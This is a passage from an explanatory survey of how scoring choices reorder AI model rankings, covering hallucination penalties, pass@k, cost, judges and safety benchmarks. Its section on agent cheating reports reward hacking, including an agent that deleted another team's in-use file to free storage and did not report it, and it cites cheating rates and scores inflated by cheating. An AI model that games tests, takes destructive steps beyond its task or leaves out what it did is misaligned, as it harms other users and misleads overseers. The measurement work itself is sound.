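| Single steps right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Exact match on ten steps | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 90.4% |

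On exact match, the first three models all seem unable to do the task, and the ability seems to appear between the fourth and the sixth. A small test makes this effect stronger, because with 100 items the smallest model has a 91% chance of scoring exactly zero. Exact match also makes it hard to rank the three smallest models, although their accuracy on single steps differs widely.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, where accuracy on longer answers rose sharply while a smoother metric rose steadily. They also reported that most of the metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, showed no emergence.

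Wei and colleagues had considered the objection in their original paper. They rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give credit for partly matching the reference answer, and the sharp rise remained on every metric. They left out tasks such as unscrambling a word, where credit for matching some of the words makes no sense.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, adds that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation, still show jumps when the metric changes. It also questions the test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify emergence. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of 8.5, which is the total rise of 85 points divided by the median increase of 10 points between successive models. That falls below the threshold for emergence, even though the last model scores far higher than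 the others.

Du and colleagues looked for jumps within training runs in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They tested models saved at different points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability the model gave the correct choice and the Brier score, both of which can change gradually. All three began to improve once the model's pre-training loss, its error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. This is good evidence that the metric did not create the threshold, although improvement that begins at a threshold may still be gradual.

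*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. When tested on adding longer numbers than those in training, the models fell into two groups, one much better than the other. The two groups remained when exact match was replaced by a continuous metric, the model's highest loss on any part of the correct answer.

The arithmetic behind the 2023 argument is sound, so a sharp rise on exact match alone doesn't establish that a model changed suddenly. But the later results include some jumps that the choice of metric can't explain. The distinction may matter little to a user who needs complete answers, since success on ten-step tasks rises from 11% to 90% over the last three models in the table either way.

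### Wrong answers and declined ones

Accuracy counts a wrong answer and a declined question equally as zero, so a model that isn't sure can only gain by guessing. Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, while model B answers 60 correctly and 5 wrongly and declines the other 35. A has the higher accuracy. If each wrong answer instead subtracts λ points, A scores 70 − 30λ and B scores 60 − 5λ. They tie at λ = 0.4, and B scores higher at any larger penalty.

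The penalty also determines when a model should answer. If it has a probability q of being right, answering earns an average of q − (1 − q)λ, and declining earns 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if q/(1 − q) is greater than λ. To reward answers only above a confidence of t, an evaluator sets the penalty at

λ = t / (1 − t)

Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose this rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. The rule is equivalent to the net benefit formula, with correct answers as true positives and wrong answers as false positives. B scores higher once the penalty exceeds 0.4, which corresponds to a threshold of 29%, so B is the better choice for anyone who wants a model to answer only when it is at least 30% sure.

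Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They suggest stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions instead. An evaluator could then raise the threshold and check whether the model declines to answer more often. They also want established benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because the tests that developers already use encourage guessing.

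*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that training can also encourage guessing if it rewards a model only for correct answers, and adds a reward for stating confidence accurately. With a squared-error penalty on the stated confidence, a model can't raise its total reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and saying so. If a model is right with probability p and says so, its average penalty is p(1 − p), which leaves a total reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². This is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right.

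### Three scores for factual knowledge

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from Artificial Analysis, reports three scores for the same answers. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines them:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly.
- Hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.
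- Net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100.

In the example above, model A has a hallucination rate of 100% and a net score of 40, while B has a rate of 12.5% (5/40) and a net score of 55.

At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. But Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put their hallucination rates at 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave about as many wrong answers as right ones, and GPT-5 gave more. Anthropic's models led on net score because they hallucinated less, as Artificial Analysis (2025) reported at the time. Later leaderboards also had different winners on different scores:

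| Date | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) | GPT-5.5 (57%) | Grok 4.20 |
| After GPT-6 Astra, autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (44) | Claude Fable 5.1 (67%) | MiniCPM5-1B (1%) |
| After Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (67) | Claude Fable 5.2 (79%) | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon (4%) |

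The last row uses a revised set of questions, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the other rows. On the revised set, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks just below Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy, but it hallucinates on 59% of the questions it doesn't get right.

A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence that a model is useful. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and MiniCPM5-1B, the winner in the second row, is a very small model. The rate also doesn't show how many wrong answers a user will get. A model that gets 80 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8 has a higher rate (60%) than one that gets 50 right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25 (50%), although it gives fewer than half as many wrong answers.

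The penalty for wrong answers can determine which of two Anthropic models ranks higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but that the hallucination rate had also risen, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 thus gave wrong answers to 23.8% of all questions, compared with 22.0% for Fable 5. Its shares of right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so the models tie if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a right one. Fable 5.1 scores higher if the penalty is smaller than the credit, and Fable 5 scores higher if it is larger.

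A larger penalty would also change the order at the top of the current leaderboard. Judging by its accuracy and net score, Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to about 12% of questions. At a penalty of 9, it would score roughly −29, which is worse than a model with a hallucination rate of 4% that got only one question in eight right. This assumes that the models would answer the same way whatever the penalty. Fable 5.2 might have declined more questions if the instructions had stated the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues recommend.

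Models also decline questions for reasons unrelated to confidence. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that refused many questions about biology and cybersecurity, and customers could choose to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published its scores both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when the older model answered the refused questions, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Its score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The higher GPQA score shows what a customer with the option switched on would get, but it measures two models working together.

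### Any success or every success

A model can give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over all the problems. Pass^k (read as "pass-hat-k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the two are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

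pass^k = p^k

Suppose model A always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem half of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt (k = 1) | **60%** | 50% |
| At least one success in four (pass@4) | 60% | **93.75%** |
| Four successes in four (pass^4) | **60%** | 6.25% |

B already leads on pass@2, by 75% to 60%. It is the better choice for a programmer who has reliable tests and can discard failed attempts. A company that wants an agent to handle refunds can't use B, because a customer who gets the wrong refund doesn't benefit from a better attempt the agent might have made.

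*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes an intermediate standard, G-Pass@k, which requires at least a chosen share of the k attempts to succeed. Any share up to 1/k gives pass@k, and a share of 1 gives pass^k.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) uses a curve called Cover@τ to explain what pass@k leaves out. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves with a probability of at least τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of this curve, with weights proportional to (1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1 all values of τ count equally, and as k grows the weight moves towards low values. In the example, B leads for every τ up to 0.5 and A leads above that. Values below 0.5 carry half of the weight at k = 1 but 94% of it at k = 4. As k grows without limit, pass@k counts a problem as solved if the model has any chance of solving it.

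A model can even lead on pass@k at every k without being the more reliable one. If A solved the same 40% of the problems on every attempt and never solved the rest, B would lead at k = 1, and its lead would grow with k. But only A would have any problems it could be relied on to solve every time.

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each problem and check whether any succeeds, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues introduced a better estimator, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, sets out. The evaluator makes n attempts, where n is at least k, counts the c that succeed, and computes

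pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all failures. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, pass@4 is 1 − 35/210, or 83%. The matching estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which is zero here because k is 4 and only three attempts succeeded. Both formulas require independent attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises researchers who treat the test cases for one program as if they were separate attempts.

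Even this estimator is noisy when k is close to n, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that the resulting rankings are unstable. If k equals n, each problem scores either 0 or 1, and one lucky success is enough to score 1. *Don't Pass@k* also criticizes pass@k for lacking a variance formula, which means evaluators have to approximate the uncertainty by resampling. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) has since derived a formula for a fixed number of attempts.

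A version of the A and B example occurs when developers train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This usually raises pass@1 but can lower pass@64, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this stage of training, because the trained model chooses its best approach more often and stops trying unlikely ones that occasionally work. When pass@64 does fall, the trained model ranks above the original by pass@1 but below it by pass@64. The guide recommends pass@1 for claims about what users will get and pass@k for claims about what a model can do, and tells developers not to switch between them to make a result look better.

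Pass@k can be a better guide than single-answer scoring when a developer plans to train a model further. *MaP* (2025) trained 12 small models in different ways, ranked them, gave them all the same further training (fine-tuning) and ranked them again. With a single answer per problem, half of the 66 pairs of models changed order between the two rankings, which is no better than chance. With pass@16, only 15 pairs did. The share of reversed pairs fell steadily as k rose. This is consistent with the warning about instability, which concerns values of k close to the number of attempts. But 12 small models are a narrow basis for a general rule, and larger values of k take more computation to test.

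### The price of a better score

Many leaderboards ignore cost. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks into one score, along with the average cost of running each model on a task:

| Model, at its highest effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | **58** | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
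| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | **$1.27** |

Of the three, those with higher scores also have higher prices, so none beats another on both. The best choice depends on how much the buyer would pay per task for one more point on the index. Sol is best if that amount is less than about $2.50, Astra if it is between $2.50 and $3.80, and Opus if it is higher. These thresholds are rough because the scores are rounded, and the true gap between Opus and Astra could be anything from almost zero to nearly two points.

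The effort setting, which controls how much a model works on a task, can matter more than the choice of model. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, for ten times as much. Sol at maximum effort scores 20 points higher than Opus at low effort and costs 29 cents more per task.

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no rival beats it on both score and cost. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on the index and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. But most of the models on the frontier for score and cost per task were OpenAI's, and the rest were from Anthropic and Meta. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model two months earlier, at about 15% of the cost.

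Cost can also separate agents with equal scores. Artificial Analysis reported that when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the firm's Coding Agent Index at about 60% of the cost, and on its main index of the time at about 40% of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on the coding index, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor, but both new models reached the cost frontier at several effort settings.

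### How the agent reached its result

An agent can pass a test without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

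The order of the two leading models therefore depends on what the evaluator measures:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Place on the Intelligence Index | **1st** | 2nd |
| Place on AA-Omniscience accuracy | **1st** | 2nd |
| Building interactive 3D scenes (rating from human votes) | 1271 | **1318** |
| Planning and acting in robotics tasks | 75 | **79** |
| Runs with cheating (lower is better) | 4.1% | **0.8%** |

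These rows come from tests of different qualities, so they aren't strictly rank reversals. A buyer has to decide how much each quality matters. Both models cheat far less than most of their rivals. An average over scenarios can hide a problem concentrated in one of them. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average rate of 4%. A buyer whose work resembled that one scenario would need the results for each scenario.

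Scoring the same runs with and without counting passes by cheating can also produce a true rank reversal. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that the average score of 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when passes by cheating no longer counted, and that cheating had inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A score that counts cheating as success can suggest an ability that the model doesn't have.

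### Passing the tests or satisfying the maintainer

An AI system can pass a test without cheating and still produce work of little use. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a problem from a real software project and runs the project's tests on the agent's patch (its proposed change to the code). For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of such projects whether they would accept patches that had passed. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The patches came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR adds that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would, so the result doesn't establish a fixed limit on what they can do.

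If maintainers rejected the same share of every agent's passing patches, all the scores would fall but the ranking would stay the same. The ranking can change when some agents' passing patches are better than others'. Suppose agent X passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers would accept 45% of its passing patches, while agent Y passes on 70% and maintainers would accept 60%. X passes the tests more often, but Y produces usable patches on 42% of tasks, compared with 36% for X.

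The company Cognition designed a benchmark, FrontierCode, around the maintainer's decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that models can already write correct code and that the open question is whether they write good code. Graders run tests that the agent can't see and apply criteria written by the maintainers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, these include whether the patch breaks anything else, has a clean style and follows the project's conventions. FrontierCode 2.0, from October 2026, has 132 tasks, and a patch that fails any essential check scores zero.

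Claude Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode 2.0 with 46% in Artificial Analysis's October tests, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, all at 42%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which checks the results of work done through typed commands, Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 67%. Artificial Analysis classes Kimi as an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), although its developer had not yet released it. The best open-weight model on FrontierCode 2.0 scored 28%, so Kimi seems to have been at least 18 points behind Opus there. The two benchmarks also contain different kinds of task, so the grading rule may explain only part of the change in which model leads.

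The software that runs an agent can affect its score as much as the grading rule does. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only this software shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Two published scores may therefore differ even when the model and the metric are the same.

A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the systems is good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

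## Changing the reference answers, the threshold or the judge

A researcher can separate the effect of the marking from that of the tasks by storing each system's outputs and scoring them in several ways. Any change in rank must then come from the marking. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) calls this re-scoring and distinguishes it from re-generation, where a new prompt or setting makes the systems produce new outputs, so a change in rank may also come from differences in how the systems behaved.

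### Correcting the reference answers

Reference answers contain mistakes that can favour one system over another. Suppose a set of documents states 100 facts, but the annotators recorded only 60 of them. One system reports 50 facts, all among those 60. Another reports 90 facts, all true, but the annotators recorded only 55 of them.

| | Cautious system | Bolder system |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against the 60 recorded facts | **0.91** | 0.73 |
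| F1 against all 100 facts | 0.67 | **0.95** |

With the incomplete references, the metric counts 35 of the bolder system's true facts as false alarms. When the annotators add the 40 missing facts, those 35 become true positives, and the bolder system gains five misses for the facts it didn't find. The cautious system found none of the 40, so it gains 40 misses.

*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) describes an example from relation extraction, the task of finding facts in a document that link two people, places or things. Researchers in this field often report a gap, which is a system's F1 on facts stated within one sentence minus its F1 on facts that span several. A small gap suggests that the system reads well across sentences. On 498 documents from the DocRED benchmark, the gap was 0.0309 larger for an ATLOP system than for a P3M system. Scoring the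 same predictions against a corrected set of reference answers changed this difference to −0.0053, which made the ATLOP system's gap the smaller one.

The new difference is small enough to be noise, with a 95% interval from −0.0190 to 0.0086. The shift of 0.0363 between the two differences is too large to be noise, with an interval from 0.0204 to 0.0529. So there is good evidence that the correction erased P3M's advantage, but not that ATLOP now has one. The correction added 10,887 facts to these documents. About 71% of the added facts span several sentences, compared with 58% of the original ones, and the systems that Lu and colleagues audited had already found between 1,344 and 5,854 of the added facts. The correction therefore helped some systems much more than others, mostly those on one side of the gap.

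The result has two important limits. The systems are stand-ins that the team trained itself, because the published versions, run with their own code, scored 3.6 to 10 points below their published results. The reversal is also exploratory, because it is not one of the three comparisons that the team set out to confirm in the analysis plan it registered in October 2026. However, it remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

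Re-scoring ranks models that have already been trained, and the methods behind them may rank differently after retraining. A method called DREEAM is reported to beat ATLOP by 0.33 points of F1. Among the stand-ins, DREEAM also led with the original references, by 0.61 points, but ATLOP led by 2.15 points with the corrected ones. Lu and colleagues then retrained both methods on corrected training data, and DREEAM led by 0.48 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.88. Someone choosing between the models trained on incomplete data should therefore prefer ATLOP, while someone about to train a new model on corrected data has a slight reason to prefer DREEAM.

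Other corrections have changed scores a lot but rankings very little. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models tend to get wrong. When the team accepted the label that both of its judges named as correct, alongside the original, the best model's accuracy rose by 10.5 points on a sample of 598 images. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.90, which means only about 5% of pairs of models changed order. The judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found, so a full correction might have changed more.

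*BenchMarker* (2026) removed flawed questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and re-ranked ten language models. Removing questions that were available online or that a model could answer by a shortcut changed no ranks, but removing badly written questions moved models by up to two places, more than removing questions at random did. Lu and colleagues found that stricter tests cut scores on one programming benchmark from 79.4% to 65.6% without changing the order of three models.

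Narrow leads are again the easiest to reverse. When annotators revised TACRED, another relation-extraction benchmark, 88 of the 990 pairs among 45 systems changed order. In 40 of those 88 pairs, the two systems had been within half a point of each other.

### Why renaming labels changes nothing

Some benchmark revisions only rename the labels. Lu and colleagues prove that such a revision cannot change accuracy or F1, as long as the evaluator applies the new names to both the systems' answers and the references. If "employer" becomes "works for" in both, the same answers match their references as before, so accuracy stays the same. Each class also keeps its counts of true positives, misses and false alarms, so its F1 doesn't change, and neither does any plain average over the classes.

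The proof fails for metrics that use the class names themselves, such as one that gives extra weight to a class called "employer" or one that gives partial credit for labels with similar spelling. In a test with six classes, renaming left accuracy and both kinds of averaged F1 exactly the same, but changed a metric with weights attached to names by 0.003.

In one collection of sentences with grammatical labels, renaming labels had no effect on the tracked score, while moving items from one class to another changed it by 0.86 points. An evaluator can therefore ignore the renamed labels in a revision and look only at the items that changed class.

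### One threshold for every system

Lu and colleagues made 57 checks on 21 pairs of relation-extraction systems, changing one part of the scoring each time. The ranking of the two systems reversed 13 times. Ten reversals came from changing the threshold above which a system reports a fact, three from changing the reference answers and none from changing the scoring function. Noise is unlikely to explain 11 of the 13. The other two came from changing the reference answers.

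All ten threshold reversals involve replacing each system's usual threshold with a fixed threshold of 0.5. A fixed threshold suits a system whose scores behave like probabilities. ATLOP and its relatives instead learn a separate threshold for each case, and their raw scores are meaningful only relative to that threshold. Using 0.5 lowers their F1 by 47 to 61 points. The naive Bayes model in Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' example had the same problem, since it ranked cases well but gave poor probabilities.

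The team looked at how published studies set the threshold and could classify ten papers. Seven used learned or adaptive thresholds, one used a fixed threshold, and two didn't say. Few evaluators would therefore make the change that produces the ten reversals, so the reversals shouldn't be counted as ten separate reasons to doubt published rankings. Papers that don't say how they set the threshold are a more practical concern, because readers can't tell whether their results are comparable with anyone else's.

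Changing the scoring function also reversed no pairs on this task, but it can on others. Lu and colleagues re-scored 16 German-to-English translation systems with different metrics. Two common ones are BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, and chrF, which counts shared character sequences. BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings. Replacing BLEU with chrF reversed the order of three of the 120 pairs of systems, and replacing it with BERTScore reversed ten. Changing the human translations used as references had an effect of similar size. Among 21 English-to-German systems, it reversed between 12 and 24 of 210 pairs, depending on the metric.

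### Declaring a tie

If reasonable scoring rules disagree about two systems, an evaluator can decline to rank them. Lu and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure:

1. List the acceptable scoring rules before comparing the systems.
2. Put the scores from each rule on a common scale and average them for each system.
3. Redraw the test items many times and recompute the difference between each pair of systems.
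4. Declare a tie if the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

They tried it on two translation contests from 2019, using BLEU, chrF and BERTScore as the rules.

| | German to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems | 120 | 105 |
| Pairs that the metrics order differently | 11 | 3 |
| Of these, pairs declared tied | 11 | 3 |
| All ties declared | 56 | 25 |
| Ties where at least one metric finds a clear difference | 37 (66.1%) | 22 (88.0%) |
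| Agreement with human ranking, average of the metrics (tau) | **0.700** | 0.752 |
| Agreement with human ranking, best single metric (tau) | 0.683 | **0.771** |

The procedure caught all 14 reversals, but it declared ties for almost half of the German-English pairs. Lu and colleagues call the ties in the fifth row false ties. The term is a little harsh, since a clear difference on one metric may not be real. Still, a buyer who needs to choose one system would often get a tie from this procedure where a single metric would have ranked one system higher.

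Ties covered a smaller share of the reversals in other data. In translation contests from 2021, which the team had not used to develop the procedure, ties covered 73% of 180 reversals. The best single metric covered 69% by the same test, so most of the protection seems to come from reporting uncertainty and little from averaging the metrics. On the relation-extraction systems, ties covered only three of the 13 reversals.

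Based on a few datasets, Lu and colleagues suggest that the procedure works when fewer than about one pair in ten changes order under some rule. In the relation-extraction data, 12 of 21 pairs changed order. In such cases, they advise evaluators to choose one rule and defend it. That seems right, particularly for the corrected references, because averaging over the old and new references gives known mistakes as much weight as their corrections.

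### Getting the answer out of the text

Before a program can mark a language model's response, it has to find the answer in the text. By 2024 this step was a known cause of unstable rankings. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya et al., 2024) tested 11 models on MMLU and found that small format changes moved some of them by up to eight places in the ranking. The changes included replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols, always putting the correct answer in the same position, and selecting the model's answer in a different way. Llama 2 7B scored 41.8% on the standard test, 66.4% when the correct answer was always A, and 23.4% when it was always D.

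Rewording the instructions slightly, or giving the model irrelevant examples, had little effect on the models' ranking. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that some models were much more sensitive to changes than others of similar size, but they couldn't establish why.

The models in that study are now old, but Berriche and colleagues found larger effects in September 2026. They audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two of their examples re-score stored outputs:

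- Primus-Merged, a model specialised in cybersecurity, scored 0.3% on one benchmark when its response had to match the reference exactly. It scored 80.0% when the response only had to begin with the correct answer.
- On another benchmark, the scoring program could read only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 responses, and both were correct. The benchmark left unreadable responses out of the total, so it gave Gemma 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%.

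Multiple-choice questions allow another choice. The evaluator can let the model write a response and extract the answer, or can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the available choices. On a benchmark called RedSage-Bench, this decides which of two models is better:

| | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer extracted from the written response | 45.7% | **85.9%** |
| Choice with the highest probability | **86.6%** | 59.2% |

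The first row should matter more to a user who will read the model's responses, if the extraction works. A low score there can mean that the model doesn't know the answer, or that it writes the answer in a form the program doesn't recognise. The only way to find out which is to read some of the responses.

Other problems are simply errors, like the copied cells in the gene studies. One benchmark limited responses to five tokens (short pieces of text), but GPT-5.4's provider required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The scoring program counted a few letters in the error messages as correct answers, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%.

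To measure how these details affect rankings, the team reran all eight benchmarks with one consistent set of rules for prompts, extraction and scoring. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Spearman's rho between the old and new rankings ranged from −0.47 to 0.73. The negative value comes from a test of only 100 questions, but redrawing the questions rarely changed the direction of the larger moves. All four specialised cybersecurity models fell by three to seven places on that test, which matters to anyone buying a specialised model because of its leaderboard rank.

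The new rankings aren't necessarily right, because they come from new outputs and rely on a language model to extract the answers. Berriche and colleagues also had to settle questions that the benchmarks leave open, such as whether a partly correct answer deserves credit. Two benchmarks ask models to identify the group behind an attack, but one offers a lenient score that gives credit for naming a related group, while the other marks each answer right or wrong. The tau-b between their rankings of the ten models is only 0.24.

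An evaluator with a preferred winner could exploit this freedom. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three small open models on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and related qualities. It varied the prompt template, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the output and the method of reading the answer, keeping each setting close to common practice. On every benchmark, at least one pair of models changed order. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, all six possible orders occurred.

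This is close to a worst case, because three models of similar size are easier to reorder than a leaderboard of models that vary widely in ability. Li and colleagues also ran one model through three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal settings. Its score on TruthfulQA varied by 21.7 points because the packages score different things. For example, one compares the probabilities of full answers, while another compares the probabilities of the letters A to D.

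### Changing the judge

When a language model judges the outputs, replacing it with another can change the ranking. *Pinned and Still Unstable* compared judges' rankings of ten models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. A Gemini judge ordered about eight of the 45 pairs of models differently from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a tau of 0.64) and about 13 differently from Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.42). Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the ranking, where the differences between models' scores were also closest to the noise.

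The study also checked 15 claims about how models compare. With a single judge, 12 held up in all 10 repeated runs, but only 8 held up with every judge. In one comparison, only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, while three Claude judges preferred Qwen. This fits a known tendency of judges to favour models from their own family, although one case isn't enough to establish it.

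A change of judge matters less when the judge decides only part of the score. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, replaced GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge of 11 models. Spearman's rho between the two judges' rankings was 0.66 for the share of answerable questions that models got right, and 0.91 for a broader measure called calibrated accuracy. The likely reason is that calibrated accuracy also includes unanswerable questions, which the benchmark marks by looking for keywords instead of using a judge.

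Averaging over many items can also hide a judge's unreliability. Lu and colleagues had three small open models judge 2,000 translations from 16 systems. The judges' rankings of the systems agreed fairly well with the human ranking (tau of about 0.7), but between 47% and 63% of their verdicts changed when they saw the same two translations in the opposite order. Such a judge may be adequate for ranking systems over thousands of items, but not for deciding which of two translations is better.

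### Prompts and scorers in safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark usually combines a set of harmful requests with a scorer, which consists of a judge, its instructions and a rule for when a response counts as unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the two by applying every scorer from five benchmarks to every set of prompts, for 25 combinations. All five benchmarks draw on AI companies' usage policies. They tested 13 open models: four standard ones, three that someone had modified to stop them refusing requests, and six that others had trained further, some for fields such as finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked the same response.

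The scorers differed widely in what they counted as unsafe. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses to prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer taken from | Responses marked unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost any answer as unsafe, whereas JailbreakBench's scorer requires specific harmful details. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of their comparisons of rankings because it marks 97% of responses unsafe and so can hardly separate one model from another.

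Khan and Hadfield-Menell then measured how much a model's unsafe rate moved when they changed either the scorer or the prompts and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models, with a p-value of 0.05. They call this suggestive, which is fair for a borderline result from a small sample. The effect also can't be traced to one part of the scorer, because the judge, the instructions and the threshold all change together.

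Rankings were much less stable in the middle than at the top and bottom. Gemma 2 was among the three safest models in every combination, and two of the modified models were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one model trained for finance spanned nine positions, and another finance model and a medical one each spanned six. These ranges include changes of prompts as well as changes of scorer. A regulator could use almost any of these combinations to identify the most dangerous models in the sample, but shouldn't rely on just one to choose between two models in the middle.

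Agreement between benchmarks also varied with the type of harm. To test convergent and discriminant validity, Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked whether different benchmarks' rankings for the same type of harm agreed more closely than one benchmark's rankings for different types. The average Spearman's rho for fraud was 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 within one benchmark, but for privacy it was 0.29 and 0.69. Results for political campaigning and for the category of hate, harassment and violence were similar to those for privacy. In those areas, a model's rank depends more on the choice of benchmark than on the type of harm it is meant to measure.

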